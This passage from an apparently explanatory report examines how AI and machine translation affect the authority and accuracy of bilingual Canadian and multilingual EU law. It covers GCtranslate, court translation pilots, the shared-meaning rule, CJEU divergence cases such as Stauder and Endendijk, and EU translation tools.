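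The case for the rule is therefore strongest for criminal offences and weakest for benefits, but the Supreme Court of Canada still uses it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Statutory interpretation, abuse of process and election spending* describes *Piekut v Canada (National Revenue)* (2025), which concerned when a person stops being a student under bankruptcy law. The Court reminded lower courts to consult the French version and confirmed that the narrower version reflects the shared meaning. Torys' *Supreme Court gives guidance on mobility rights and bilingual Charter interpretation* (2026) likewise describes how courts look for the narrowest shared meaning and reject it only if it conflicts with the statute's purpose and context. A lawyer advising the farmer today would have to assume that the omission in the French version might count against her.

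### Why translated judgments are different

The Official Languages Act also requires federal courts to publish their decisions in both languages, but under different rules. Section 20 applies to every court or tribunal that Parliament has created to decide disputes. Some decisions must appear in both languages at the same time, and a 2023 amendment added those with "precedential value", meaning that later courts may follow them.

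Other final decisions may appear first in one language and then "at the earliest possible time" in the other. A court may also issue an important or precedent-setting decision before translating it if waiting for the translation would harm the public interest or cause injustice or hardship to a party. Courts have more to translate promptly because of the 2023 amendment, and some are using AI to help.

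Karine McLaren, a Canadian scholar of bilingual law, has found that no rule gives the two versions of a judgment equal authority. The structure of the Official Languages Act supports her finding. Section 13 makes both versions equally authoritative only for texts covered by its part of the Act, which deals with legislation and similar documents. Section 20, in the part on the administration of justice, has no such wording. Under that section, a later version takes effect from the same date as the first, but there is no rule for resolving differences between them.

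Suppose a Tax Court judge writes in English that a taxpayer "must" keep receipts to claim a deduction, and the French translation uses *devrait* ("should"). The parties know who won, so the error may not affect them. But a later taxpayer who reads only French may throw her receipts away. At her hearing, the government would cite the English version and argue that the judge wrote it. She could reply that the court published the French version, and that the Act gives it effect from the same day as the English.

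The government has the better argument about what the judge meant, because a particular judge usually writes the reasons for a judgment in one language, whereas a whole legislature votes on both texts of a statute. But if courts always preferred the original, people who read only one language could not rely on translated judgments. The witness on openparliament.ca who collected differences between translated judgments warned that people could interpret the law differently depending on which version they used, and that only someone who reads both would notice.

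Under section 20 of the Act, a decision isn't invalid merely because the court issued it in only one language. But the Act gives no method for dealing with a faulty translation.

### Quebec's priority for French

Quebec has a different rule for its own statutes and regulations. In 2022 its legislature added section 7.1 to the Charter of the French Language, the province's main language law. Under that section, the French text prevails if the French and English versions differ and the ordinary rules of interpretation can't properly resolve the difference.

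This would often produce the rule that the legislature intended, because Quebec normally drafts its statutes in French and translates them into English, so an error is more likely to be in the English. If an LLM left livestock out of the English version of a Quebec compensation law, and the ordinary rules of interpretation could not resolve the difference, section 7.1 could restore the farmer's claim. But if the mistake was in the French version, the farmer would lose the claim, because the French would prevail over the correct English.

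The constitutional difficulty is section 133, which binds Quebec as well as Parliament. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down provisions of the same language law that made only the French text of Quebec statutes official. The court held that Quebec had to enact its statutes in both languages and could not change that requirement on its own. Quebec also can't use the constitution's notwithstanding clause to avoid the requirement, because the clause lets a legislature override only certain Charter rights, not section 133.

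Quebec can argue that section 7.1 leaves both versions official and operates only as a last resort. That makes it milder than the provisions the Court struck down. However, section 7.1 applies only when the ordinary rules fail, which is when equal authority matters most. An English-speaking Quebecer could lose a case solely because the clear and official text she relied on was in English.

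## AI translation in Canada's government and courts

Canada's federal government has an AI translation tool that now produces more text than its professional translators do. The government intends the tool for routine internal documents, where a mistranslation doesn't change the law. The federal courts separately use AI to help translate their decisions, and readers rely on those translations to learn what the law is.

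### GCtranslate

The Translation Bureau, which serves Parliament and federal departments, developed GCtranslate to translate between English and French for federal employees after losing work to free online tools. Reevely and Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, reported from internal documents that demand from departments fell by 17% in 2023–24, although public servants were writing more. The Bureau concluded that many of them were using the free tools, which could leave government text on servers outside Canada.

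The Bureau had worked with translation software for decades. In *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), a talk published by the Canada School of Public Service, Zepporah Toh, an official who worked on the tool, said the first automated translations were of weather alerts, in about 1977. The Bureau's translators got neural machine translation in 2017 and a version trained on legal text in 2022.

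The Bureau trained the tool on 8 billion words of its own bilingual texts, according to the Government of Canada's news release *GCtranslate* (2025). The tool should therefore favour the government's established terms over those common on the web. It could also repeat the Bureau's past mistakes, including any machine errors that translators accepted after they began using NMT. In *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), the Government of Canada promises to retrain the tool periodically on data that professionals have selected.

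The Bureau launched the tool on June 10, 2025, at first only in its own department, Public Services and Procurement Canada. By late September six organizations had it, including the Department of Finance and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The wider rollout began on April 30, 2026, and will continue until March 2027.

GCtranslate was available to 69 organizations by June 30, 2026, and had translated about 380 million words, roughly a million a day since its launch. These figures come from the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*, which also puts the output of language professionals at about 253 million words, in all languages, for the year to March 2026.

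About 70% of GCtranslate's translations were from English to French and 30% from French to English, compared with 93% and 7% for the professionals' work for departments. The tool probably handles many texts that nobody would have sent to a translator, such as a French email that an English-speaking colleague wants to read. Toh also said that employees use it for everyday translations that never went to the Bureau, so the 380 million words don't represent an equal loss of work for translators. If the 70% applies to words, GCtranslate has produced about 266 million words of French, and French speakers are the main readers of its mistakes.

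There is little evidence that its translations are faithful. The Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a set of slides for users, reports a satisfaction rate above 90%. But users who don't know the other language well can judge only whether a translation arrived quickly and reads smoothly. Both news releases mention that translators evaluate the output, but neither gives a score or an error rate. Toh also recalled that the team had to deliver the tool quickly and didn't have time to get all the government's usual project approvals. That may not have affected the translations, but it makes published test results more important.

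### When a professional must check the output

The Bureau's slides list documents in which errors could have serious consequences. Acts, regulations and orders come first, and the list also includes Cabinet papers, contracts and health advisories. The slides recommend AI translation for informal emails, personal notes and minutes of internal meetings.

In May 2026, part of this advice became a rule. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, departments that have GCtranslate should use it as their default AI tool for routine internal translation. They must have a professional translator review any "high-impact" translation. For other translations, the Secretariat only strongly recommends a review, and doesn't specify that a professional should do it. It will reassess the notice within two years.

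| Text | Is GCtranslate suitable? | Is professional review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, personal notes, minutes of internal meetings | Yes, according to the Bureau | No, but the Secretariat strongly recommends some review |
| Public web pages, documents for ministers | Errors could be serious | Yes |
| Acts, regulations and orders | Errors could be serious | The notice doesn't name them, but the rule for public-facing text should cover them |

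The rule is stricter than the earlier federal guidance, *Using new language technologies and machine translation*, which only recommended professional revision for machine output that an organization planned to distribute. However, the notice defines "high-impact" only by example, as text for the public or for ministers, so someone in the department has to decide whether a document qualifies.

Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a message sent to the agency's staff the same month, is less strict. It strongly recommends consulting the Bureau about high-visibility content or text that could create legal risks. An employee who read only that message could think professional review of a public web page was optional.

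The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* advises users to ask whether an error could mislead someone, lead to legal action, endanger health or violate someone's language rights. If any answer is yes, professionals should review the translation or translate the text themselves. Under this test, any binding text would need a professional, and so would many internal ones.

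The Bureau also tells users to review the output carefully, but many people use the tool because they don't know the other language well. In one of the Bureau's examples of a bad translation, which predates GCtranslate, an English sign tells people to put their keys and phones "in a bin", and the French version has *dans une poubelle*, "in the garbage". An employee who didn't know the word *poubelle* would approve the sign.

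An unreviewed internal text can also affect a law indirectly. Suppose a department's policy memo reads, "Inspectors may enter a home only with the occupant's consent," and an employee uses GCtranslate to prepare a copy for the French drafter. If the output omits "only", the drafter may write a section that leaves room for other grounds for entry. The English drafter has the correct memo, so the two would probably notice the difference when they compared their texts. But Salembier lists misheard instructions among the causes of divergences in co-drafted laws, and a memo between colleagues doesn't obviously need professional review.

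The Department of Justice, whose lawyers draft federal bills, has had its own AI translator, JUSTranslate, since October 2023. In the first year its staff used it on about 20,000 documents, some only as tests. Reevely and Hemmadi reported in 2025 that human translators still handled official legal publications, while the department used the tool for materials such as presentations and written submissions to courts.

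### Errors in GCtranslate's first six months

MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 2026) reported many errors from GCtranslate's first six months. There is no evidence that any of them reached an act, regulation or judgment, though nothing rules it out.

The tool is unlikely to have affected the law directly in its first six months. When that period ended in December 2025, the tool was still in a small pilot that didn't include the Department of Justice. An indirect effect is more plausible. The pilot included the Department of Finance, which develops tax legislation, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the cabinet, so employees there could have used the tool on background papers for new rules.

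The number of errors is also hard to interpret without the amount of text. Toh put the total at 142 million words while the pilot was still running. If one word in 10,000 had been wrong, there would have been 14,200 errors, and most of them could have been in emails.

### The federal courts' test of three tools

The Courts Administration Service supports four federal courts, including the Federal Court and the Tax Court, and translates their decisions. It turned to neural machine translation (NMT) to cope with the 2023 amendment on decisions with precedential value. The Federal Court announced in December 2023 that it would try AI for translation, and the Service ran a pilot from March to August 2024.

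The Action Committee, which advises courts on modernization, describes the test in its *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*. The Service tested three commercially available NMT tools on 62 decisions from 13 areas of law, translating both from English to French and from French to English. Its jurilinguists graded the drafts with a common scoring grid. The Service then weighed the results alongside cost, information security and how well each tool would work with its existing software.

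This was a sensible way to choose a tool, because the graders would have to correct its output and the texts were real decisions. But the Action Committee's account doesn't give scores or name the tool the Service chose, so an outsider can't tell whether one tool was clearly the most faithful or whether price decided between three similar ones.

The sample was also too small to establish that serious errors are rare. It had fewer than five decisions per area of law on average, so a tool could have done badly in tax or patent cases without much effect on the overall result. Even if a tool had made no serious error in any of the 62 decisions, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of serious errors would be about one decision in 20.

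The Service now drafts each translation with the chosen tool and a translation memory, and a jurilinguist then works through the decision sentence by sentence. Jurilinguists update the memory every week, so their corrections and any mistakes they have accepted can quickly reach later translations.

The Service has committed to having a jurilinguist carefully review every decision translated with the tool. This is a stronger safeguard than the rule for GCtranslate, which requires review only if a department first decides that a text is high-impact. The Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes AI as an aid to the specialists who translate its decisions, and says the Service has a quality control system to ensure that translations match the original reasons and outcome. Neither document reports how many errors the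 jurilinguists find, or how many they later discover they missed.

In its policy, the Court also promises to authorize outside audits of any AI-assisted data processing it adopts. If that promise covers translation, an auditor could count the errors remaining in published decisions.

### Judges who cannot read their translated reasons

A judge reviewing an immigration decision might write, "The officer was not required to accept this explanation," meaning that the officer could accept or reject it. The correct French is *L'agent n'était pas tenu d'accepter cette explication*. A translation tool might instead produce *L'agent ne devait pas accepter cette explication*, which would normally mean that the officer should not have accepted it.

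A bilingual judge who read the translation would probably notice an error, but a judge who reads only English has to depend on the jurilinguist, even though the court will publish the French text as a version of the judge's own reasons.

The judge could have software translate the French back into English, but it might render *ne devait pas* as "did not have to", which matches the original and hides the mistake. A bilingual colleague or law clerk would be a better check, but would need time to compare the whole judgment. The jurilinguist can also ask the judge in English, for example, whether "may" expresses permission or a possibility. This works when a sentence looks doubtful, but the jurilinguist would have no reason to ask about *ne devait pas accepter*, which is ordinary French.

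Judges who read only one language also couldn't check translations of their judgments when people did all the translating. But a human translator has to understand each English sentence before writing it in French, while a jurilinguist revising a machine's draft can accept a fluent sentence after a quicker look at the English. If the judge can't read the translation, that jurilinguist may be the only person who compares the two texts before publication.

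In National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*, Karine McLaren, a scholar of bilingual law, said that experienced legal translators and jurilinguists are in short supply and don't find correcting machine output attractive. She expected this to last until the tools were about as accurate as an experienced legal translator. If courts can't recruit enough of these specialists, the ones they have will need to check more text in the same time.

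### The Supreme Court's old judgments

The Supreme Court of Canada tried machine translation on several of its decisions and found errors and inconsistencies. Stéphanie Bachand, the Chief Justice's chief of staff, told National Magazine in 2024 that translations of lower quality than the originals "would do considerable harm". The magazine doesn't report how many errors the court found or which tools it used. Translation systems have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what current models could do.

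Even an accurate translation of a judgment can misquote the law. When a judgment quotes a statute, its French version should quote the French text that the legislature enacted. Suppose an English judgment had quoted the laundering offence in *Daoust*, including the words "or otherwise deals with". A system that translated the quotation faithfully would supply French for that phrase, so readers would see quoted words that the enacted French text did not contain. To avoid this, the system or a person has to recognize the quotation, find the right historical version of the statute and copy its French text.

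Chief Justice Richard Wagner estimated in June 2024 that translating the Supreme Court's roughly 6,000 judgments from before 1970 would take about a hundred translators ten years and cost $10–20 million. These figures are hard to reconcile because they leave at most $20,000 a year for each translator. Lenczner Slaght's *Non* (2026), a law firm's note on the later court case, puts the cost at up to $68.9 million, or about $11,500 per judgment.

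Having a person edit machine translations could cut the cost of the work from $68.9 million to about $23 million, if it saved the roughly two-thirds that Xuan and Kit estimated for the Hong Kong bail ruling. However, some of the Canadian judgments are handwritten, so someone would first have to type them accurately. Any misread word would carry over into the translation, and comparing the translation with the typed copy wouldn't reveal the error.

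The pressure to translate came from Droits collectifs Québec, a civil rights group that complained to the Commissioner of Official Languages. In September 2024 the commissioner at the time, Raymond Théberge, found that any decision on the Court's website had to be available in both languages. The group also went to the Federal Court. According to National Magazine, the group wanted an apology, a timetable for the translations and $1 million in damages, which it planned to give to an organization that promotes French in the courts.

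The Supreme Court's registrar then removed all the pre-1970 judgments from the website and referred readers to other databases, Global News reported. The registrar also promised to translate the most significant ones, and as a result the translation of a small selection is now under way. Removing the rest may have reduced the Court's legal risk, but it didn't help readers who needed them in French. Droits collectifs Québec thought the response was inadequate and continued its case.

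Droits collectifs Québec lost its case in June 2026, when the Federal Court held that the Supreme Court had not breached the Official Languages Act by posting old judgments only in their original languages. The Federal Court also held that the Act doesn't require the Supreme Court to translate thousands of historical decisions (Schmitz, 2026, *Federal Court rules Official Languages Act does not require SCC to translate*). The group has taken the case to the Federal Court of Appeal (Vachon, 2026, *Traduction d’anciennes décisions*).

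If the ruling stands, the Supreme Court can keep selecting a small number of judgments and have people translate them carefully. If the group wins, the Court might have to translate thousands of judgments at once, and would have a much stronger reason to use machine translation.

Wagner also objects that the translations will "never be official versions" because the judges who wrote the decisions are no longer alive, a problem better software can't solve. The judge who writes a new decision can at least approve both texts. But that approval carries less weight when the judge can't read one of them, so the difference between old and new judgments is smaller than Wagner's argument implies. Parliament could also probably pass a law giving the old translations official status.

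### Quebec judgments and *R v Pryde*

Quebec's courts have less freedom to delay translation, because a provision of the Charter of the French Language that took effect in 2024 requires certain judgments written in English to have a French version immediately and simultaneously. SOQUIJ, the public body that publishes Quebec judgments, estimated that it would have to translate about 3,000 pages. According to National Magazine, it considered hiring translators, sending the work to outside firms and using AI.

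To publish both versions together, someone has to translate the judgment while it is still secret. In *R v Pryde* (2024), Judge Dennis Galiatsatos of the Court of Quebec objected to using AI at this stage, calling it "alarming, to say the least" to give software a highly sensitive draft judgment. He also disclosed that the province's chief justices were worried about security and confidentiality. If a draft leaked in a criminal case, the accused could learn of a conviction before the hearing and flee.

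A secure tool on the court's own computers would largely address that concern. It would not make the translation more faithful, and the deadline makes checking harder. Suppose a judge finishes an acquittal in English on Monday and a reviser needs until Friday to compare the French version. Either the accused waits four more days for the result, or the reviser hurries. Machine translation shortens drafting, which could leave more time for revision, but a court under pressure may publish sooner instead.

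In fall 2025, the Superior Court of Québec began testing chatbots that judges can use for translation, legal research and drafting. The Court gave them to a limited number of volunteer judges in a controlled setting, partly because free AI tools pose many risks and aren't designed for courts. According to the Action Committee, the chatbots don't carry out requests to make a decision or write a judicial text. A French version of a judgment is arguably a judicial text, so judges may be able to use the translation function only for other documents.

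### The dispute over 339 positions

The Translation Bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who retire or resign. That is about a quarter of the roughly 1,300 people it employed in 2025. The 339 include administrators and managers as well as translators, so the figure doesn't show how much capacity to check translations the Bureau would lose. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) describes the dispute between the union and the government.

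The government cites falling demand as a reason for the reductions. The Bureau's business plan for 2025 to 2030 says that departments are using free websites or buying their own AI tools, and that the reductions are necessary for the Bureau's finances. The Bureau pays for much of its work from fees, and in 2025–26 the fund that receives them took in $141.6 million and spent $146.3 million. A government spokesperson, Mario Morneau, said the final number of positions could vary and that the Bureau would adjust its plans if demand for translation rose.

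The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, the union that represents federal translators, replies that the cuts will harm French speakers. More than 90% of the government's translations are from English to French, so if their quality declines, people who use public services in French will notice first. The union calls this a "two-tier system". Two other public service unions and members of Parliament from the Bloc Québécois and the New Democratic Party joined it at a press conference on October 20, according to *« Le français en paye le prix »* (Rebei, 2026).

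Kelly Burke, the current Commissioner of Official Languages, says that translations must meet the highest standards whatever the budget, and that AI can help if a qualified professional is involved to prevent errors. This goes further than the Treasury Board notice, which requires a professional only for high-impact text. Burke has not told the government to cancel the reductions.

In December the union said that AI translations increasingly go out without review (Vachon, 2026, in *Fédéral*). Antoine Hersberger, who leads the union's translation group, said that clients often expect hundreds of thousands of words within a few days because an AI tool is available. At that speed a few translators could not compare every sentence with its source. Hersberger represents people whose jobs are at stake, and his account doesn't establish how often this happens or how many errors result. Elizabeth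 Marshman, a translation scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Capital Current that she does not expect AI to eliminate human language professionals soon.

Departments are buying less translation, according to the government's figures, but that doesn't mean they need less checking, because their employees now produce hundreds of millions of words with GCtranslate. If just a tenth of the 380 million words were high-impact, professionals would have to review 38 million, nearly as many as the 43 million they translated for Parliament in 2025–26.

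Departments also have a reason not to request that review, because GCtranslate gives them a French text immediately, while a professional check takes time and usually money. Labelling a document "routine" saves both, but it also further reduces the Bureau's demand figures, which seems to justify a smaller staff. The Treasury Board could test whether this is happening by sampling documents labelled routine and counting how many should have gone to a translator.

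## European Union law in 24 languages

Courts that apply European Union law have 24 versions of a law to compare, while Canadian courts have two. Nearly all of the 24 began as translations of an English draft.

All 24 versions of the Union's founding treaties are equally authentic under Article 55 of the Treaty on European Union. For ordinary legislation, the rule comes from the Court of Justice, which stated in *CILFIT* (1982) that all the versions are equally authentic. Van der Jeught (2025), in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*, points out that the Union's basic language law, from 1958, only requires the institutions to draft and publish general legislation in the official languages. Until the end of 2021, however, the institutions translated only some regulations into Irish, because they had too few translators and too little language technology.

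### How an act gets its 24 versions

Somssich (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*, describes EU drafting as repeated rounds of translation. In theory, the institutions draft every version side by side, but the paper calls this a fiction. Experts at the European Commission write a proposal, usually in English and not in their mother tongue. Native speakers edit the English, and the Commission's translators produce the other versions. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then negotiate changes, which each institution translates as the text develops. Lawyer-linguists at the Council and Parliament check that the versions have the same legal content. The Commission's lawyer-linguists generally check only acts that the Commission adopts itself, so its proposals usually reach the negotiators without that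 check.

English dominates the later stages too. Between 83% and 87% of the documents that the Parliament's translation service handles were originally in English, according to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Lorini, Vlaic and colleagues, 2026).

Translators can't easily settle a doubt by checking another language version because, as Stefaniak notes, their colleagues are writing those versions at the same time. They can ask the drafter instead. If the question reveals a fault in the English, the drafter can still correct it because the law hasn't been adopted yet. If a machine translates the draft, the drafter may never get the question.

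The effect of a bad translation also depends on the type of act. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so its wording becomes part of national law unchanged. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation, so national drafters can often replace a badly chosen term.

### One English phrase and 23 decisions

Stefaniak reports one scholar's argument that English, as the main drafting language, leaves more room for divergence than French did because it has fewer grammatical markers such as gender. Word order can also cause divergence. If an English draft reads, "Small producers and importers shall not pay the fee," "small" could describe only the producers or both the producers and the importers.

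| Language | Translation of "small producers and importers" | Does a large importer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | *kleine producenten en importeurs* | Unclear, as in English |
| German | *Kleinerzeuger und Einführer* | No |
| French | *les petits producteurs et les petits importateurs* | Yes |

In the German, the compound *Kleinerzeuger* applies "small" only to producers, so every importer is exempt. The French repeats the adjective for importers, so large importers must pay. Both are natural translations and neither looks clearly wrong beside the English, so the difference shows only when someone compares the German with the French.

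With so many languages, even a small chance of misreading the English in each translation can make a divergence likely. If each of the 23 translations had an independent 90% chance of conveying the drafter's intended meaning, the chance that all of them did would be 0.9<sup>23</sup>, or about 9%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 79%.

Those figures assume that each translation is made independently. That is roughly true of people in 23 language departments, but a single LLM translating into all 23 languages would probably make the same choice more often. The versions would then diverge less, but most of them could contain the same wrong reading.

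### How the Court of Justice resolves a divergence

A national court that is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court of Justice, and the highest national courts normally have to. When the language versions differ, the Court of Justice compares them and then considers the purpose of the rules and how the provision fits with the rest of the act.

*Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969) concerned a Commission decision that let member states sell cheap butter to people on welfare. There were four official languages at the time, and two of the versions, including the German, required buyers to show a coupon with their name on it. The other two required a coupon that referred to the person concerned, which could mean a number instead of a name. Erich Stauder, who received benefits in Ulm, objected to revealing his name to a shopkeeper, and a German court asked whether the requirement violated his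 fundamental rights.

The Court of Justice held that nobody could interpret one language version in isolation, because the decision applied to every member state. It reasoned that the Commission wanted the coupons to ensure that only eligible people bought the butter, which a number could do as well as a name. The Commission also could not have intended stricter obligations in some countries than in others. The Court therefore chose the least burdensome reading that still served the purpose, which allowed states to put names on the coupons but did not require it.

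The drafting history supported this result. A committee reviewing the draft had proposed dropping the requirement for a name, and the Commission had meant to accept the change. The German text apparently kept wording that a late amendment should have removed.

Under Canada's shared meaning rule, a court would have started from the opposite result, that the coupon must carry a name, because a named coupon satisfies all four versions and a numbered one satisfies only two. Stauder would then have needed the evidence of purpose and drafting history to overcome that reading.

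The Court of Justice also gives no priority to the language in which a law was drafted. In *Van der Vecht* (1967), its first case on diverging versions, a Dutch worker had been hurt in a bus accident in Belgium, and the Dutch text of a social security regulation seemed to put him under Belgian insurance law. According to Van der Jeught, the Advocate General, who advises the judges, wanted to treat the French version as authoritative because the preparatory documents existed only in French. The judges instead relied on the meaning shared by the three non-Dutch versions. By the same reasoning, an English draft today has no special authority over its translations.

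The weight the Court will give to wording and to purpose is hard to predict. Van der Jeught reports that the balance varies from case to case, and that some scholars think purpose usually prevails, even against the clear meaning of a text. Relying on purpose often helps to correct translation errors, because the Court is unlikely to follow a mistranslation that defeats the purpose of an act. It helps less with a wrong deadline or threshold, because the wrong figure might serve the purpose as well as the right one.

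In *CILFIT*, Italy's highest court for civil cases asked whether it had to refer a question to the Court of Justice even when the answer was obvious. The Court said that it did not, but set demanding conditions. Before declining to refer a question, national judges had to compare the language versions and remember that a term can mean different things in Union law and national law. The Union had seven official languages in 1982, and the task became less realistic with each enlargement. Advocate General Bobek wrote in 2021 that the system works because "no one in fact applies Cilfit, certainly not to its letter".

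The Court relaxed the duty later that year in *Consorzio Italian Management*. A national court of last instance does not have to examine every language version, but it must take account of any divergence it knows about, especially one that the parties have pointed out and that it has verified.

In practice, lawyers have to look for divergences between the language versions. An importer with a large legal department can have all 24 versions checked, but a farmer with one local lawyer probably can't. Judges are unlikely to find the divergences that lawyers miss. Van der Jeught found in an earlier, limited study that Dutch judges had no systematic way of identifying them. If a translation system made an error in the Latvian version of a regulation, Latvian courts could apply the wrong rule for years before anyone compared that version with another.

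As Van der Jeught suggests, an AI tool could make it easier for national judges to compare language versions by flagging possible differences. But agreement between versions is good evidence of meaning partly because different people wrote them. If translators into German, French and Italian all understood an English phrase in the same way, they were probably right. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if one system drafted all three translations and the post-editors accepted its version of the phrase.

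In the fee example, the system might translate the text into 20 languages so that "small" applies only to producers, while a Hungarian translator asks the drafter and correctly applies it to both groups. A judge comparing the versions might conclude that the Hungarian one was wrong because the other 20 agreed. Considering the purpose of the fee would then be the main safeguard against applying the mistranslation throughout the Union.

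### The cost of relying on one's own version

Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch cattle farmer, tied up his calves with rope. The Dutch version of a directive on animal welfare restricted tethering but used the word for a metal chain, so he argued that rope was legal. In 2008 the Court of Justice noted that the German, English, French and Italian versions used more general words. It held that tying up a calf by any means counts as tethering, so Endendijk had committed an offence.

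The Court of Justice gave priority to the intended rule, whereas the Supreme Court of Canada in *Daoust* applied the narrower French text, which protected the accused. The Dutch court that had referred the case then convicted the farmer but imposed no fine, because his case had helped to clarify the law. The Dutch version kept the word for a chain until 2015.

In a similar case in 1986, a German winemaker, Hans Röser, had enriched unfinished wine with concentrate from Italian grapes. He argued that the ban on this applied only to finished table wine. The Court of Justice accepted that the German text could mean this, but the English, French and Italian versions clearly prohibited what he had done. The Advocate General called this "a very severe conclusion" but saw no alternative.

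The Court's main reason for accepting such results is that the Union needs one rule for everyone. If Röser had won, winemakers who used the German text could have sold wine that their French competitors were not allowed to make. *Schumacher* (1981) was a customs case in which the German and Danish versions seemed to require different declarations. The Court warned that differing interpretations would cause distortions contrary to the Treaty's objectives. Different rules would also encourage companies to choose whichever version suited them. The Court seems to have suspected this in that case, where a Danish company relied on the German text.

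The Court protects people much more strongly when there is no published version in their language. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), Czech customs officers had fined a wine importer for misclassifying red wine. When the offences took place, the Union had not yet published the relevant regulation in Czech in its Official Journal. The Czech authorities argued that the company was an experienced trader and could have read an electronic Czech version. The Court held that a state can't enforce a regulation against individuals until it is published in their language, even if they could have learned of it in another way. The regulation remained valid.

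A Czech trader with no official Czech text was therefore protected, even if he knew the rule, while a Dutch farmer with a faulty Dutch text was not. One practical argument for the difference is that anyone can check whether the Official Journal contains a Czech version, whereas the accuracy of a translation is often open to dispute, and many defendants could claim that a word had misled them. But the argument hardly applies to someone like Endendijk, because the Court itself agreed that the Dutch word differed from those in the other language versions.

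In *Heuschen & Schrouff* (2008), a Dutch food importer filled in a customs declaration for Vietnamese rice paper in line with the Dutch version of a regulation, which, unlike other versions, did not expressly mention such goods. The Dutch authorities had long applied the same faulty text, but three years later they demanded payment. An Amsterdam court cancelled the demand because it thought a Dutch importer could not be expected to check customs rules in other languages. The Court of Justice disagreed about the law, and in separate proceedings confirmed that the company had been negligent. It relied partly on the importer's professional experience, which had made no difference in *Skoma-Lux*.

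Van der Jeught, who works at the Court of Justice but writes in a personal capacity, proposes that the Court still decide on one meaning for the whole Union, but that national judges be able to excuse someone who relied in good faith on an inaccurate language version. In criminal cases, the state could not punish that person. The excuse would not cover bad faith or obvious mistakes, such as a missing line.

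The proposal would do little harm to uniformity, because a person could hardly claim good faith after the Court had published the correct meaning. Under it, only the misled farmer in *Endendijk* would have escaped conviction, and other farmers would have had to stop using rope after the judgment. The same reasoning supports leniency in tax and customs cases, although a trader who paid too little may already have gained an advantage over competitors.

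The proposal works less well in disputes between private parties. The employer in *Van der Vecht* benefited from the faulty Dutch text, so excusing the employer could have left the injured worker without compensation. In such a case, it seems fairer for the institution that published the error to bear the cost, but the proposal doesn't include that.

More machine translation would strengthen the case for the proposal. Van der Jeught expects AI to help detect errors like the Dutch word for a chain, but warns that AI translation could also produce language versions that seem to match but don't. Under the present rule, readers bear the consequences of errors the institutions miss, even though the institutions decide how carefully to check each language.

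### What the Commission translates by machine

The Commission launched its own neural machine translation service, eTranslation, in 2017. The service processed 19 million pages in its first year, 197 million in 2023, 764 million in 2024 and more than 890 million in 2025. The Commission's translation department produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025 (European Commission, *Key figures for 2025*, 2026), or about one for every 350 that eTranslation processed.

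Very little of that machine output can have been legislation. National authorities, small businesses and other outside users also have access to eTranslation, and many people use it only to understand a document. According to the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), the raw output either gives a general idea of a text or serves as a starting point for the department's translators.

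| Type of text | How AI is involved | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and proposals | Translators may use eTranslation suggestions | A translator is responsible for the text, and lawyer-linguists check it before adoption |
| Web pages and press releases | Translators may use the same suggestions, and staff can use a separate tool for web text | A translator, if the text goes to the translation department |
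| Working papers and incoming documents | Raw eTranslation output, and LLM tools for briefings, replies and summaries | Often only the person using the output |

Law-making accounts for 57% of the department's work, or roughly 1.4 million pages a year. This includes proposals, recommendations and international agreements as well as binding acts. Another 15% is web content and other communication with the public. The European Commission states that machine output is an optional resource for translators in all of this work. This is a safer starting point than the Canadian rule for GCtranslate, which lets each department decide whether a text needs a professional.

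Although machine translation is optional, translators may use it often, and one with a tight deadline may find it hard to reject a suggestion already on the screen. The Commission's figures don't show how many sentences in a published regulation began as machine output, how much translators changed them, or how many errors remained.

Contractors produced 36% of the department's pages in 2025. They may translate almost any document except certain sensitive, confidential or urgent ones, and staff check and evaluate their work. The department had 1,895 employees, slightly fewer than the 1,944 in 2024, and 68% of them were language experts. This works out to about 1,240 pages translated per language expert a year, plus about 700 outsourced pages to check, or around six pages of translation and three of checking per working day. This average understates the translators' workload, though it seems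 manageable, because some of the experts are terminologists or technology specialists.

Finished translations go automatically into Euramis, the translation memory that the Union's institutions share. It contains over 100 billion tokens, or about 270 million pages, and also supplies the training data for eTranslation. Linguists check this material, which makes it unusually good training data, but any machine error they accept could spread through both Euramis and eTranslation.

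The European Commission introduced its first LLM tools for drafting briefings and replies in 2024, and upgraded eTranslation with newer AI in 2025. It describes the resulting improvement in translation quality as dramatic but gives no scores.

In July 2026 the Commission released its own LLM, trained on Euramis. Slator (2026) reported that it did better in every language tested than Mixtral 8x7B, the French model it was built from, though Mixtral dates from 2023 and is a modest standard. The Commission already uses the new model in its summary tool and plans to use later versions in more of its language services. Summaries aren't law, but an official who reads only the summary of a long Polish submission could miss an important condition and draft a rule without it.

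The Commission may also use AI to check legislation. *EU plans to use AI to improve laws* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a draft plan from March 2026 for tools that would detect inconsistencies in Union laws under human oversight.

### The Parliament, the Council and the Court

The European Parliament's translation service is testing whether an LLM can learn to translate legislation. Lorini and colleagues at the service further trained EuroLLM-22B, an open model designed for European languages. For each language, they used 20,000 English sentences or other short passages with their official translations, taken from 112 legislative documents. They then tested this model and the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on other passages in all 23 target languages.

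| Model | BLEU on legislation | COMET on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B, without further training | 49.7 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.9 | 91.3 |
| EuroLLM-22B, trained on legislation | 62.0 | 92.2 |
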